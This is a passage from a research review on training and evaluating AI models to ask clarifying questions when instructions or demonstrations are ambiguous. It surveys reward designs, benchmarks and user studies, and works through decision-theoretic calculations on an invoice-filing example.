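Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They simulate several possible continuations of a conversation and average their rewards:

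reward = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity rating.

The length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for it, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The best trained version solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same small model prompted to ask questions, and it used less text. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The 46.3% rise in interactivity in simulated tests is weaker evidence, because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

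*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and Gerstenberg, 2024) had already trained a model to ask useful questions. The model questions a simulated person with hidden preferences. A second model that knows those preferences writes a good response to the person's task, and training favours questions that make the first model more likely to produce that response. The data contained 25,500 person-task pairs. After two rounds of training, the model's responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. This is evidence that models can learn to ask useful questions, but it doesn't show that each question was worth the person's time.

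### Why a bonus for asking backfires

Rewarding every question is a simple way to make a reluctant model ask more, but it also produces needless questions. Suppose the model earns 10 points for filing an invoice correctly and none for a mistake, so a point corresponds to a minute in the earlier example. Suppose also that the user answers correctly and the model must file every invoice itself. The table gives the expected reward for each choice.

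| Invoice | Guess | Ask, with a bonus of 2 | Ask, with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: small, unpaid | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Y: large, paid | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| W: small, paid | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Z: large, unpaid | 10 | 12 | 9 |

With the bonus, the model learns to ask about every invoice, including Z. If it can ask repeatedly, five pointless questions about Z earn as much reward as filing it correctly. With a penalty of 1 per question, the model learns the policy that the earlier calculation gave, without needing the probabilities.

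Even with the right penalty for asking, a model would learn to guess about X if training only copied the highest-scoring conversations, because a lucky guess earns 10 points and asking earns 9. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by averaging each action's score over the possible intentions before choosing which action to imitate. For X, guessing then averages 6 points and asking averages 9.

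Their reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model is told α and β before each conversation, and their values vary during training, so one model learns to behave differently at different costs. It can also list answers for several interpretations, which is worthwhile if extra words cost little.

When Berant and colleagues raised the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20 points, the trained model asked in 18% of conversations instead of 55%. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not in its training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only given instructions about the penalties, asked more often as the penalty rose. The trained model was less reliable on individual queries than in its overall rate of asking. When the higher penalty changed whether it should ask, it made the right change only 45%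 of the time.

### Three methods from 2026

Three recent methods use different rewards to teach a model what to ask and when. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trains a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete reports of software problems. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk and tests it mainly on questions about financial documents. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a wider range of tasks, including travel planning and customer service.

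| | CLARITI (April) | CIGAsk (September) | CLEAT (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Training data | 3,000 examples of questions, then 1,000 software reports | About 1,300 example conversations, then queries from a set of 15,087 | Simulated tasks, with 16 situations for each of 120 updates |
| Simulated user | None in training; GPT-5 in tests | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

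### Rewarding questions about important facts

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested which facts matter by removing different kinds of information from software reports and having an agent attempt the repairs. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributes to success when combined with the others. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure had the largest value, 0.34, and external references had the smallest, 0.065. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the exact order isn't reliable.

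These weights form part of CLARITI's reward, which averages four scores:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

The first three metrics measure the share of questions that ask for something new, the share that don't repeat stock questions, and the share that the user can answer. Relevance is the average weight of the facts requested. A set of questions that fails an early check receives no reward, so the model can't earn points by asking for facts already in the report.

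The researchers used these scores because running a full repair for every set of questions would have taken too much computation. They did measure actual repairs on 250 incomplete reports in the final test.

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

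CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap in success between working from incomplete reports and working from complete ones. When the answerability score was left out of training, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Success was 32.0% without the relevance score.

The reward has no explicit penalty for each question. Poor questions lower CLARITI's average scores, which discourages it from asking them, but a useful question can lower an average too. If the model asks about an error (weight 0.34) and also asks how to implement the repair (weight 0.184), its relevance score falls from 0.34 to 0.26, even though the user might be glad to answer both questions.

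### Crediting a question for its answer

CIGAsk measures what the user's reply contributes. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks for more context, gets no new information and answers wrongly. The trained model asks which period the user means and finds the right figure.

To score a question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply:

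gain = ln P(right answer | reply included) − ln P(right answer | reply removed).

If the reply raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the question earns 0.33 points. A vague question whose reply leaves the probability unchanged earns no points. Unlike information gain about the rule, this measure excludes information that doesn't affect the result.

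The copy has to stay fixed; otherwise the reward would change as the model's judgement changed. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% under the original method.

The gain applies only to questions the model asks, so CIGAsk adds a further reward for deciding correctly whether to ask.

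| Query | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a query has probability p of being ambiguous, the expected reward from this table is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for answering directly. Asking is better whenever p is above one third, even before counting any improvement in the answer. The penalty discourages questions about clear queries, but the rewards still favor asking about many queries that are probably clear.

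The final reward also includes the accuracy of the answer. Removing parts of the reward showed what each contributed.

| Reward used in training | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without credit for the reply | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the reward for deciding correctly | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

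Rewarding accuracy alone rarely led the model to ask, even though asking carried no penalty. The full method gave the best answers but asked many needless questions. Only 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about 61% of the queries on which the model asked were clear. The same method did much better on another model, Gemma 2, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues report a single training run for each result, so some of this difference may be chance.

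### Learning what a question is worth

Neither CLARITI nor CIGAsk directly compares asking with what the model would have achieved otherwise. CLEAT does this by running the same conversation in different ways, with the user's hidden goal unchanged:

value of a question = average result after asking it − average result after continuing without it.

A typical comparison runs two continuations without a question, two with a promising question and one with an alternative question. A small additional network, the controller, learns to predict the differences in their results from the conversation alone. The main model learns from the same results how to ask questions, use the replies and complete the task. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

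For invoice X, with the rewards from the earlier table, asking gains 9 points if X belongs in Review, because the guess would have been wrong. If X belongs in the inbox, asking loses 1 point. The controller can't see which case it is in, so over many examples it learns the average:

0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.

This is the value of information minus a penalty for asking, learned from experience instead of calculated from a list of rules. A question's benefit also depends on how well the model uses the reply, and there is none if the model ignores the reply or becomes good enough to succeed without asking. CLEAT therefore keeps updating the controller as the model improves. When Huang and colleagues stopped these updates early, average results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

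IN3 tests whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones. CLEAT made the right choice 83.95% of the time. The best alternative, a model trained to imitate example conversations, scored 77.47%. An untrained method based on the value-of-information approach of Dong and colleagues scored 71.91%, and the untrained model scored 65.74%.

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, but some leads were small. In telephone customer service, it completed 24.9% of tasks and the best alternative completed 24.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Recognizing that something is missing is easier than finding out what it is. On IN3's incomplete instructions, CLEAT recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for questions only if a benchmark specifies one, so its high score on IN3 isn't evidence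 that it can weigh a question against the user's time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish guidance for their models. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warns that an assistant asked to clean up a user's desktop might delete all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions.

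According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should avoid reading instructions too literally or too loosely. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working instead of waiting for a reply, but pausing to check is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

So both companies expect their agents to make some assumptions without asking, and to take more care when a mistake would do harm. This resembles the decision-theoretic view, but the guidance gives no numbers, so the model still has to judge how likely it is to be wrong and how much an interruption matters.

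### A training recipe for demonstrations

CLARITI, CIGAsk and CLEAT start from a written request, a query or a game, not from examples of a rule, so their experiments don't test the proposal to extend their approach to demonstrations. The closest task is one of CLEAT's games, in which the agent has to identify a hidden target by asking questions. CLEAT hadn't trained on that game but scored slightly higher than the alternatives, 57.7% against 54.9%.

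A version for demonstrations could work as follows:

1. Sample a hidden rule, such as "move unpaid invoices to Review", from a large and varied collection.
2. Generate two or three demonstrations that fit this rule and several others. In some rounds, choose demonstrations or new cases that leave no doubt about what to do, so the model also learns when not to ask.
3. Let the model ask questions, act or leave cases for the user. A simulated user who knows the hidden rule answers.
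4. Score the model on new cases it hasn't asked about as well as those it has, and subtract the cost of its questions and of any work it leaves to the user.

Suppose the model has to file X, Y, W and Z, earning 10 points for each correct result and losing 1 point for each question. If it always acts on "over $10,000", it averages 32 points across the possible hidden rules. If it asks about X and then acts on the likeliest remaining rule, it averages 37. If it also asks about Y whenever X belongs in Review, it averages 38.6. Training could therefore teach it to ask a second question only when the doubt left by the first answer would lose it more points, on average, than asking would.

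Demonstrations have a practical advantage over open-ended requests. If the hidden rule is a program, the simulated user can answer any question about a particular case by running it, rather than relying on a language model that might misunderstand. The designer can also check automatically whether other rules in the collection fit the demonstrations but give different answers on the new cases. This check provides the ambiguity labels that CIGAsk needs, at least for the rules in the collection.

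The new cases should resemble the user's actual work, so that the model loses a point and gains nothing when it asks about a kind of invoice the user never receives. The simulated users should also choose their demonstrations in different ways, because a model trained only on carefully chosen demonstrations might read too much into which invoices an office worker happened to move.

### One simulated user and one cost

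A trained policy may work better with the simulated user than with real people. CIGAsk's simulated user always knows what it meant, replies in under 20 words and asks for a more specific question if the model is vague. A model trained with such a user has little reason to learn what to do when someone misunderstands a question or doesn't know the answer.

Errors by the simulated user can also make training less effective. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and CIGAsk asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight conversations, the small model's replies matched the intended meaning in only one. It answered "Fiscal Year 2019", for example, when the intended meaning was the first two quarters. A 7-billion-parameter model gave replies consistent with the intended meaning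 in all eight and produced nearly the same training results as GPT-4o.

Training with several kinds of simulated user might make a policy less dependent on any one user's habits. For this reason, Zhang, Knox and Choi used different simulators for training and testing. CLEAT's experiments used the same model for both, so they provide less evidence that its policy would work with a different user.

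Training with a fixed penalty for each question causes a different problem. Suppose a model is trained with a penalty of 1 point per question and a reward of 10 points for a correct result. It should ask whenever its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the user is busy and a question takes up 5 minutes, the penalty should rise to 5 points and the threshold to 50%. The model would keep asking about X and Y, even though it should now guess if they can't wait. An untrained method such as REVOIR can use the new penalty immediately.

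Berant and colleagues give the model the cost as an input, which avoids retraining it, but someone still has to supply the right number. They suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, and leave that for future work.

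## Whether a learner can tell that its demonstrations are ambiguous

A learner can weigh whether a question is worth asking only if it realizes that the demonstrations are ambiguous. Every view except guessing assumes that the learner has several interpretations to compare, whereas a learner that guesses can act on one rule without considering another. In the invoice example, the learner started with three interpretations, but a language model that sees two invoices move to Review has to think of them itself.

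### Which of two rules a model follows

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a language model follows when two fit its demonstrations equally well. In one test, they gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled reviews. Those labelled 1 were all positive film reviews, and those labelled 0 were all negative reviews of restaurants or other services, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The models then labelled 1,200 reviews on which the two rules disagreed, such as praise for a restaurant.

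The models usually relied on sentiment. The instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, did so 92% of the time when the alternative was topic and 99% when it was the final punctuation mark. The two models differed more when the labels could show whether one sentence followed from another. Text-davinci-002 used this logical relation in 66% of cases, while the original model, davinci, used it in only 32% and more often relied on features such as genre or shared words. On toxic comments, neither model used one feature clearly more often than another.

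Si and colleagues then tried to make the models follow the other feature. The table gives results for text-davinci-002, with sentiment as the competing rule and each change tested separately.

| Change to the prompt | Followed topic | Followed punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that contradict sentiment | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Labels that hint at the intended feature | 99.5% | 3.4% |
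| An instruction to use the intended feature | 98.9% | about 15% |
| An explanation after each example | 73.6% | 49.5% |

The model's preference for sentiment over topic was easy to reverse, but its preference for sentiment over punctuation was not. Even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted sentiment, the model still followed it 98% of the time. A strict version-space learner would have dropped sentiment after the first contradicting example. This is also a problem for learning by guess and correction, because a language model may keep its rule after a correction.

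These models are now several generations old. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) ran a related test on two Qwen models. The models saw two, four or eight example pairs, such as countries paired with sports, and had to complete a new pair. They were consistently more accurate when the examples identified the intended relation than when they were ambiguous, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found almost the opposite weakness to the one with punctuation. Models had to infer an operation such as addition from several examples, and a single wrong example could mislead them. Its effect also depended on its position in the list, which should not matter to a learner that updates a posterior.

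All three studies measured which answers the models gave. A model that follows sentiment 99% of the time may have considered and rejected punctuation, or may never have considered it.

### Comparison with an ideal learner

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared models with an ideal learner that makes perfect use of its examples. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, but only one of these determines its label. The models labelled 20 sentences in turn and received the right answer after each. The ideal learner guesses at random until the answers reveal which feature matters and then makes no mistakes. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of the ideal learner, so the models kept making mistakes after the examples had shown which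 feature mattered.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous examples from four of their six tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight sentences. Similar training on unambiguous examples did not improve performance. This supports using ambiguous demonstrations to teach a model when to ask, although this model learned to use further examples, not to ask for them.

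Even models that labelled the sentences well often couldn't name the feature they were using. Such a learner would struggle to ask whether the animal or the place matters, but it could still ask for the label of a sentence about a duck in a museum.

In a more practical example from the same paper, two demonstrations created online storage for employees with Japanese names, and both placed it in a Japanese data region. For an employee called Margaret Richards, a model might keep that region or choose another to match the name. Text-davinci-002 did both, and it changed the region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one demonstration with a name from a given group almost eliminated the problem for that group. But the user would first have to notice the wrong region, which may be hard because the commands can be long.

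### Whether uncertainty leads to the right question

A learner might not need to list its interpretations if its uncertainty about individual cases showed it what to ask. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested this on photos of land birds and water birds. In the training photos, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, so a model could easily learn to recognize water instead of water birds. It requested labels for the photos x with the highest value of

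−max over labels y of P(y | x),

which are the ones where it was least confident in its best guess. Among the four invoices, this rule picks X, as information gain did.

Photos with mismatched backgrounds separate the two rules, and the model requested far more of them than random selection would have. It matched random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. On three other collections, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as the model did. Image models that had not been pretrained did no better, and sometimes worse, when they chose their own examples. Pretraining had made bird type and background easier to tell apart in the model's internal representation, which may explain the difference. If so, uncertainty helps a learner detect ambiguity only between features it already represents.

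The bird model could also search a large pool of photos for doubtful cases. An assistant with two demonstrations has to recognize a doubtful case when it arrives and then decide to ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often recognize ambiguity but don't ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to respond, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but they did so in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases.

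The models were also worse at recognizing ambiguity than 60 to 80% suggests, because they labelled many clear questions ambiguous too. A model that labelled 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would catch 70% of the ambiguous ones. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, but the small 2026 models that asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort suggest that models still tend to answer directly.

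Larger models may be better at recognizing that demonstrations are ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. One model could therefore detect an ambiguity in the demonstrations that another misses.

### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Two benchmarks show in more detail how models handle ambiguous requests. Both test written instructions, not demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from examples.

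Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 programming problems and made each ambiguous in three ways: by removing the goal, by removing a constraint, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key", for example, became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". They told 11 coding agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. The agents still failed in three main ways:

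- **Silent assumptions.** CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking. This was the most common failure when agents had only one turn.
- **Generic questions.** Some agents asked for "more details" without specifying which, and the simulated user had no useful reply.
- **Invented constraints.** Some agents made up a condition, such as that the data was already sorted, and carried on.

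GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details over a conversation, but Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, recovered 40%. The software around a model may therefore matter as much as the model itself in determining whether it asks. Since the agents had explicit instructions to ask, the results probably overstate how often they would ask unprompted.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied how a simulated user replied and had the model choose, after each message, whether to ask or answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 92 to 96% of the time when the user was vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong, which meant it needed to ask again. When the user replied precisely, it chose correctly only 37% of the time, because it kept asking. Qwen-2.5-7B chose correctly 97% of the time with precise users but only 37 to 60% of the time with the other four kinds.

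These results seem to reflect a general tendency to ask or to answer more than a judgement about what is still unclear. The benchmark may exaggerate this tendency, because it assumes that one precise reply resolves a request, when a further question might sometimes be reasonable. But Luo and colleagues also found that small models improved when they kept an explicit record of which details were known, missing or contradictory. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 71% to 88%.

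The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But ambiguity is probably harder to notice in demonstrations than in instructions, because two invoices in a folder don't contain a vague word the agent can ask about, such as "organize" in an instruction to organize a list.

### When the right rule is missing

A learner that notices several interpretations may still miss the right one, as with the rule "invoices from this supplier". Suppose the user instead wants to review only invoices from new suppliers, and both demonstrated invoices happened to come from new suppliers. If invoice Z comes from an established supplier, the learner's three rules again agree on the wrong result. The learner is therefore certain about Z and calculates that asking would have no value.

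Asking about other invoices may not reveal the mistake either. The most efficient plan for the three rules was to ask about X, and then about Y only if X belonged in Review. The table shows what the user would say about both invoices, depending on who sent them.

| Supplier of X | Supplier of Y | Does X go in Review? | Does Y go in Review? | Rule that fits both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | yes | yes | "every invoice" |
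| New | Established | yes | no | "unpaid" |
| Established | New | no | yes | "over $10,000" |
| Established | Established | no | no | none |

With the efficient plan, the learner always ends up certain of a wrong rule. If the user says that X doesn't belong in Review, the learner settles on "over $10,000" and never asks about Y. In the last row, asking about Y would have shown that none of the three rules was right. So a question whose answer the learner thinks it already knows can still test its list of rules, although information gain and value of information both score it at zero.

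### Where the candidates come from

Which interpretations a learner is likely to miss depends on how it builds its list. Program search can cover every program in its language that fits the demonstrations, so it misses only what the language can't express. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) notes that the language's design imposes a strong bias. For example, a language whose programs read only the current invoice can't express a rule about new suppliers, because identifying a new supplier requires past invoices.

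A language model can easily express "new suppliers only", but it may not generate that interpretation. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a programming task with two readings and an example that clearly illustrated the first. All 20 programs sampled from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. A learner that took agreement among samples as a sign that the task was clear would have gone ahead with the wrong program. Running the programs on the example could have exposed the error.

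Disagreement among attempts is more informative. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made programs vary more, both between models and between attempts by the same model, and suggests using this variation to detect ambiguity. But agreement among a few samples is weak evidence that a task is clear. If a model has a 5% chance of producing the right rule each time, 20 independent samples will all miss it 36% of the time.

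Robots usually start from a list of features. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot has such a list, which may come from an engineer, from training or from a language model. No combination of weights can represent a feature that isn't on the list. Detecting neglected features from how much they vary across demonstrations, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* does, is also limited to features on the list.

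*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games so that the agent can revise its list of possible goals during a conversation, adding and removing goals written in ordinary language. If the user mentioned a new supplier, the agent could add the missing rule. Asking "Why did you move these two?" might prompt the user to mention the supplier, whereas "Does X go in Review?" allows only a yes or a no.

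### Noticing that nothing fits

A learner can also look for signs that none of its candidates explains what the person does. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot has no feature for distance to the table. If it assumes the person is nearly always rational, it will interpret the push as evidence about some other feature.

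Their robot instead estimates how rational the person appears to be, along with what the person wants. For each set of weights θ and each level of rationality β, it calculates

P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β).

When no weights explain the person's input well, the robot infers a low β for all of them, as if the person were acting at random, and changes its estimate of the person's goal less.

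The invoice learner could do the same with its error rate. Suppose the user files 12 more invoices, and the learner's best rule predicts only seven of them correctly. If the user follows that rule but misfiles one invoice in twenty, the probability of that record is 0.95⁷ × 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000002. If the user's choices are unrelated to the rule, the probability is 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, which is more than 1,000 times higher. The learner should conclude that its best rule doesn't describe this user. It still can't tell whether the user is following another rule or choosing arbitrarily, but either way it should stop filing invoices by that rule.

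This method needs evidence that contradicts the candidates, and two or three demonstrations may not provide any. The original two invoices fit all three rules, so the learner would have no reason to doubt its list. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. They expect this to happen more often when the robot considers a wider range of goals, and say that only much more input can resolve it.

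### Which views survive poor detection

Guessing and correcting works best if the user checks the results. A learner that files Z in Review doesn't need to know that other rules exist. When the user moves Z back to the inbox, the correction contradicts all three rules and shows that the list is incomplete. If nobody checks, the guesses can become less reliable without anyone noticing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that language models often guess unstated requirements correctly, but do so inconsistently and are more likely to get worse at it after an update. A saved workflow could therefore start misfiling invoices even though its demonstrations haven't changed.

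Assuming that the user chose the demonstrations to teach is more dangerous when the learner hasn't thought of the rule the user meant. This assumption shifts probability only among the rules the learner has thought of, so the learner becomes more confident in one of them and asks less.

If the right rule isn't on the list, the learner isn't guaranteed to get it right by asking until one program remains or by acting only when the programs agree. Asking about unfamiliar cases, as Plaut and colleagues propose, would help if the learner's measure of familiarity included the supplier. Otherwise Z would look like any other large unpaid invoice. A trained policy may recognize the kinds of ambiguity it saw in training, but the experiments with ambiguous sentences don't show that it would recognize a rule unlike any it saw there.

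In the decision-theoretic view, a learner can allow for a missing rule by reserving some probability for "none of these". Suppose it reserves 10% and assumes an unknown rule would be equally likely to put Z in Review or leave it in the inbox. Filing Z in Review then has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would waste 10 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, so a one-minute question isn't worth asking. If a mistake would waste 100 minutes, the expected loss is 5 minutes, and the learner should ask even though all three of its rules agree. It could estimate how much probability to reserve by tracking how often users overturn decisions on which all its rules agreed.

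## Whether people answer well and notice wrong guesses

The invoice calculations assumed that the user answers every question correctly, and the case for guessing assumed that the user notices the learner's mistakes. Real people sometimes answer wrongly or miss mistakes, and how often they do so can change whether the learner should ask, guess or leave the invoice alone.

### How often answers are right

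Barnaby and colleagues tested their questions on 18 computer science students who had never used the tools. For each task, a student read a short description, looked at an example and then answered every question the software asked. Socrates asked multiple-choice questions about what the program should do. The older systems, SampleSy and SmartLabel, asked for the right output for a particular input, so the student had to write out a table or a JSON file, or select objects in a photo.

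| Kind of task | Multiple choice: correct | Multiple choice: seconds | Giving an output: correct | Giving an output: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 60.5 | 86.7% | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 59.9 | 54.1% | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 45.5 | 57.9% | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 25.6 | 57.8% | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 48.2 | 64.1% | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The difference in time was statistically significant only for tables, where typing out the answer took 38 seconds longer.

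Many of the wrong outputs were slips that a student could make while understanding the rule. One student apparently miscounted the messages sent to a recipient. Another overlooked a bicycle partly hidden in the background of a photo. Multiple choice also has an advantage, because a student who picks one of four options at random will be right a quarter of the time but has almost no chance of typing the right table by luck.

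Other errors may come from the study's set-up, in which students answered for an imaginary user. One task was to match each object's name to its id. The correct program wrote "null" for an object with no id, but a student left that object out. The task description that Barnaby and colleagues quote doesn't mention missing ids. People working on their own data might know what they want in such a case, or might never have thought about it.

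A wrong multiple-choice answer can do more damage than a wrong table because it fits at least one of the remaining programs, so the software accepts it and discards the right program. The miscounted table probably matches none of them, so the software can detect the error and ask again. Socrates needed about four questions per task. If each answer has an 88.5% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, all four are right only 61% of the time. Socrates achieved a perfect score with a simulated user, but it would score much lower with these students unless it could recover from a wrong answer.

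### What a doubtful answer is worth

The two overall rates can show how much accuracy matters for invoice X, the small unpaid one, which belongs in Review with probability 0.4. As before, a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes, asking takes 1 and leaving the invoice for the user takes 3.

At 64.1% accuracy, the learner would reason as follows:

1. The user says "Review" with probability 0.4 × 0.641 + 0.6 × 0.359 = 0.472. This answer is wrong 45.7% of the time, so acting on it would waste an expected 4.57 minutes. The learner should hold back and leave the invoice for the user, at a cost of 3.
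2. The user says "not Review" with probability 0.528. This answer agrees with what the learner already thought and is wrong 27.2% of the time. Acting on it wastes an expected 2.72 minutes, slightly less than leaving the invoice for the user.
3. The total, including the question, is 1 + 0.472 × 3 + 0.528 × 2.72 = 3.85 minutes.

At 88.5%, the learner should act on either answer, and the total is 1 + 0.115 × 10 = 2.15 minutes.

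| What the learner does about X | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Asks, and answers are right 88.5% of the time | 2.15 |
| Leaves it for the user without asking | 3 |
| Asks, and answers are right 64.1% of the time | 3.85 |
| Guesses without asking | 4 |
| Asks at 64.1% and always obeys the answer | 4.59 |

So the learner should ask if the rate is the higher one and leave the invoice alone if it is the lower one. If it had to obey every answer, asking at the lower rate would be worse than guessing.

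The less reliable answer saves only 3 − 2.85 = 0.15 minutes per invoice, about 9 seconds, and the question itself takes a minute. Asking therefore saves time only if one answer serves at least seven invoices like X, all waiting at once. With seven, leaving them takes 21 minutes and asking takes 20.96.

For a single invoice like X, asking is better than leaving it whenever answers are right more than 80% of the time. By that standard, the students' multiple-choice answers about JSON would not be reliable enough, but the tables they typed out would be. A question's difficulty can matter as much as its format. "Does this $200 invoice go in Review?" is much easier than either of the students' tasks, so a real user would probably answer it correctly more often than the students did overall in either format.

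The students also had nothing else to do. They took about the assumed minute to answer either kind of question, but someone in the middle of other work would need more time to get back to it. Even at 88.5% accuracy, asking about X is worthwhile only if the whole interruption takes less than 1.85 minutes.

### Whether questions lead to better results

Mayer and colleagues measured the errors left in people's finished work. They had 29 people extract data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. Each person used a different interface for each file. The basic one showed the extracted data and let the user add examples. The second added Program Navigation, for correcting parts of the program. The third added Conversational Clarification, which poses questions to the user about text that the candidate programs handle differently.

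The researchers checked 31 values that were easy to get wrong and didn't tell participants about their errors. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with Program Navigation, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). The two additions did not differ significantly from each other. Completion time did not differ significantly either, but participants could pause whenever they liked, which would make a real difference hard to detect.

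The clearest contrast was that 93% of people used the question pane when it was available, but only 45% used the program viewer, even though the software opened each one automatically. On a seven-point scale, people rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 on average and Program Navigation at 4.2. Users have to suspect an error before they look for a way to fix the program, but a question points them to a doubtful place they might not have checked.

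Mayer and colleagues suggest that Program Navigation may have reduced errors simply because people spent longer looking at the screen. The questions might have helped partly for the same reason. More than 50 people left the study before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks they completed, but the ratings come only from the 29 who finished. If people who disliked the tool were more likely to leave, the ratings are too favourable.

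A later study separates the effect of questions from that of explanations. *Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes scripts for cleaning up tables. Users can edit a few cells as a demonstration, type instructions, or both. If the request is ambiguous, a language model asks multiple-choice questions. Each of 38 people used three versions of the system.

| Version | Average minutes | Average attempts | First script wrong | Confidence (1 to 7) |
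|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the script | 6.4 | 2.00 | 57% | 5.31 |
| Editable step-by-step explanation | 5.1 | 1.66 | 49% | 6.18 |
| Explanation and questions | 3.5 | 1.43 | 34% | 6.34 |

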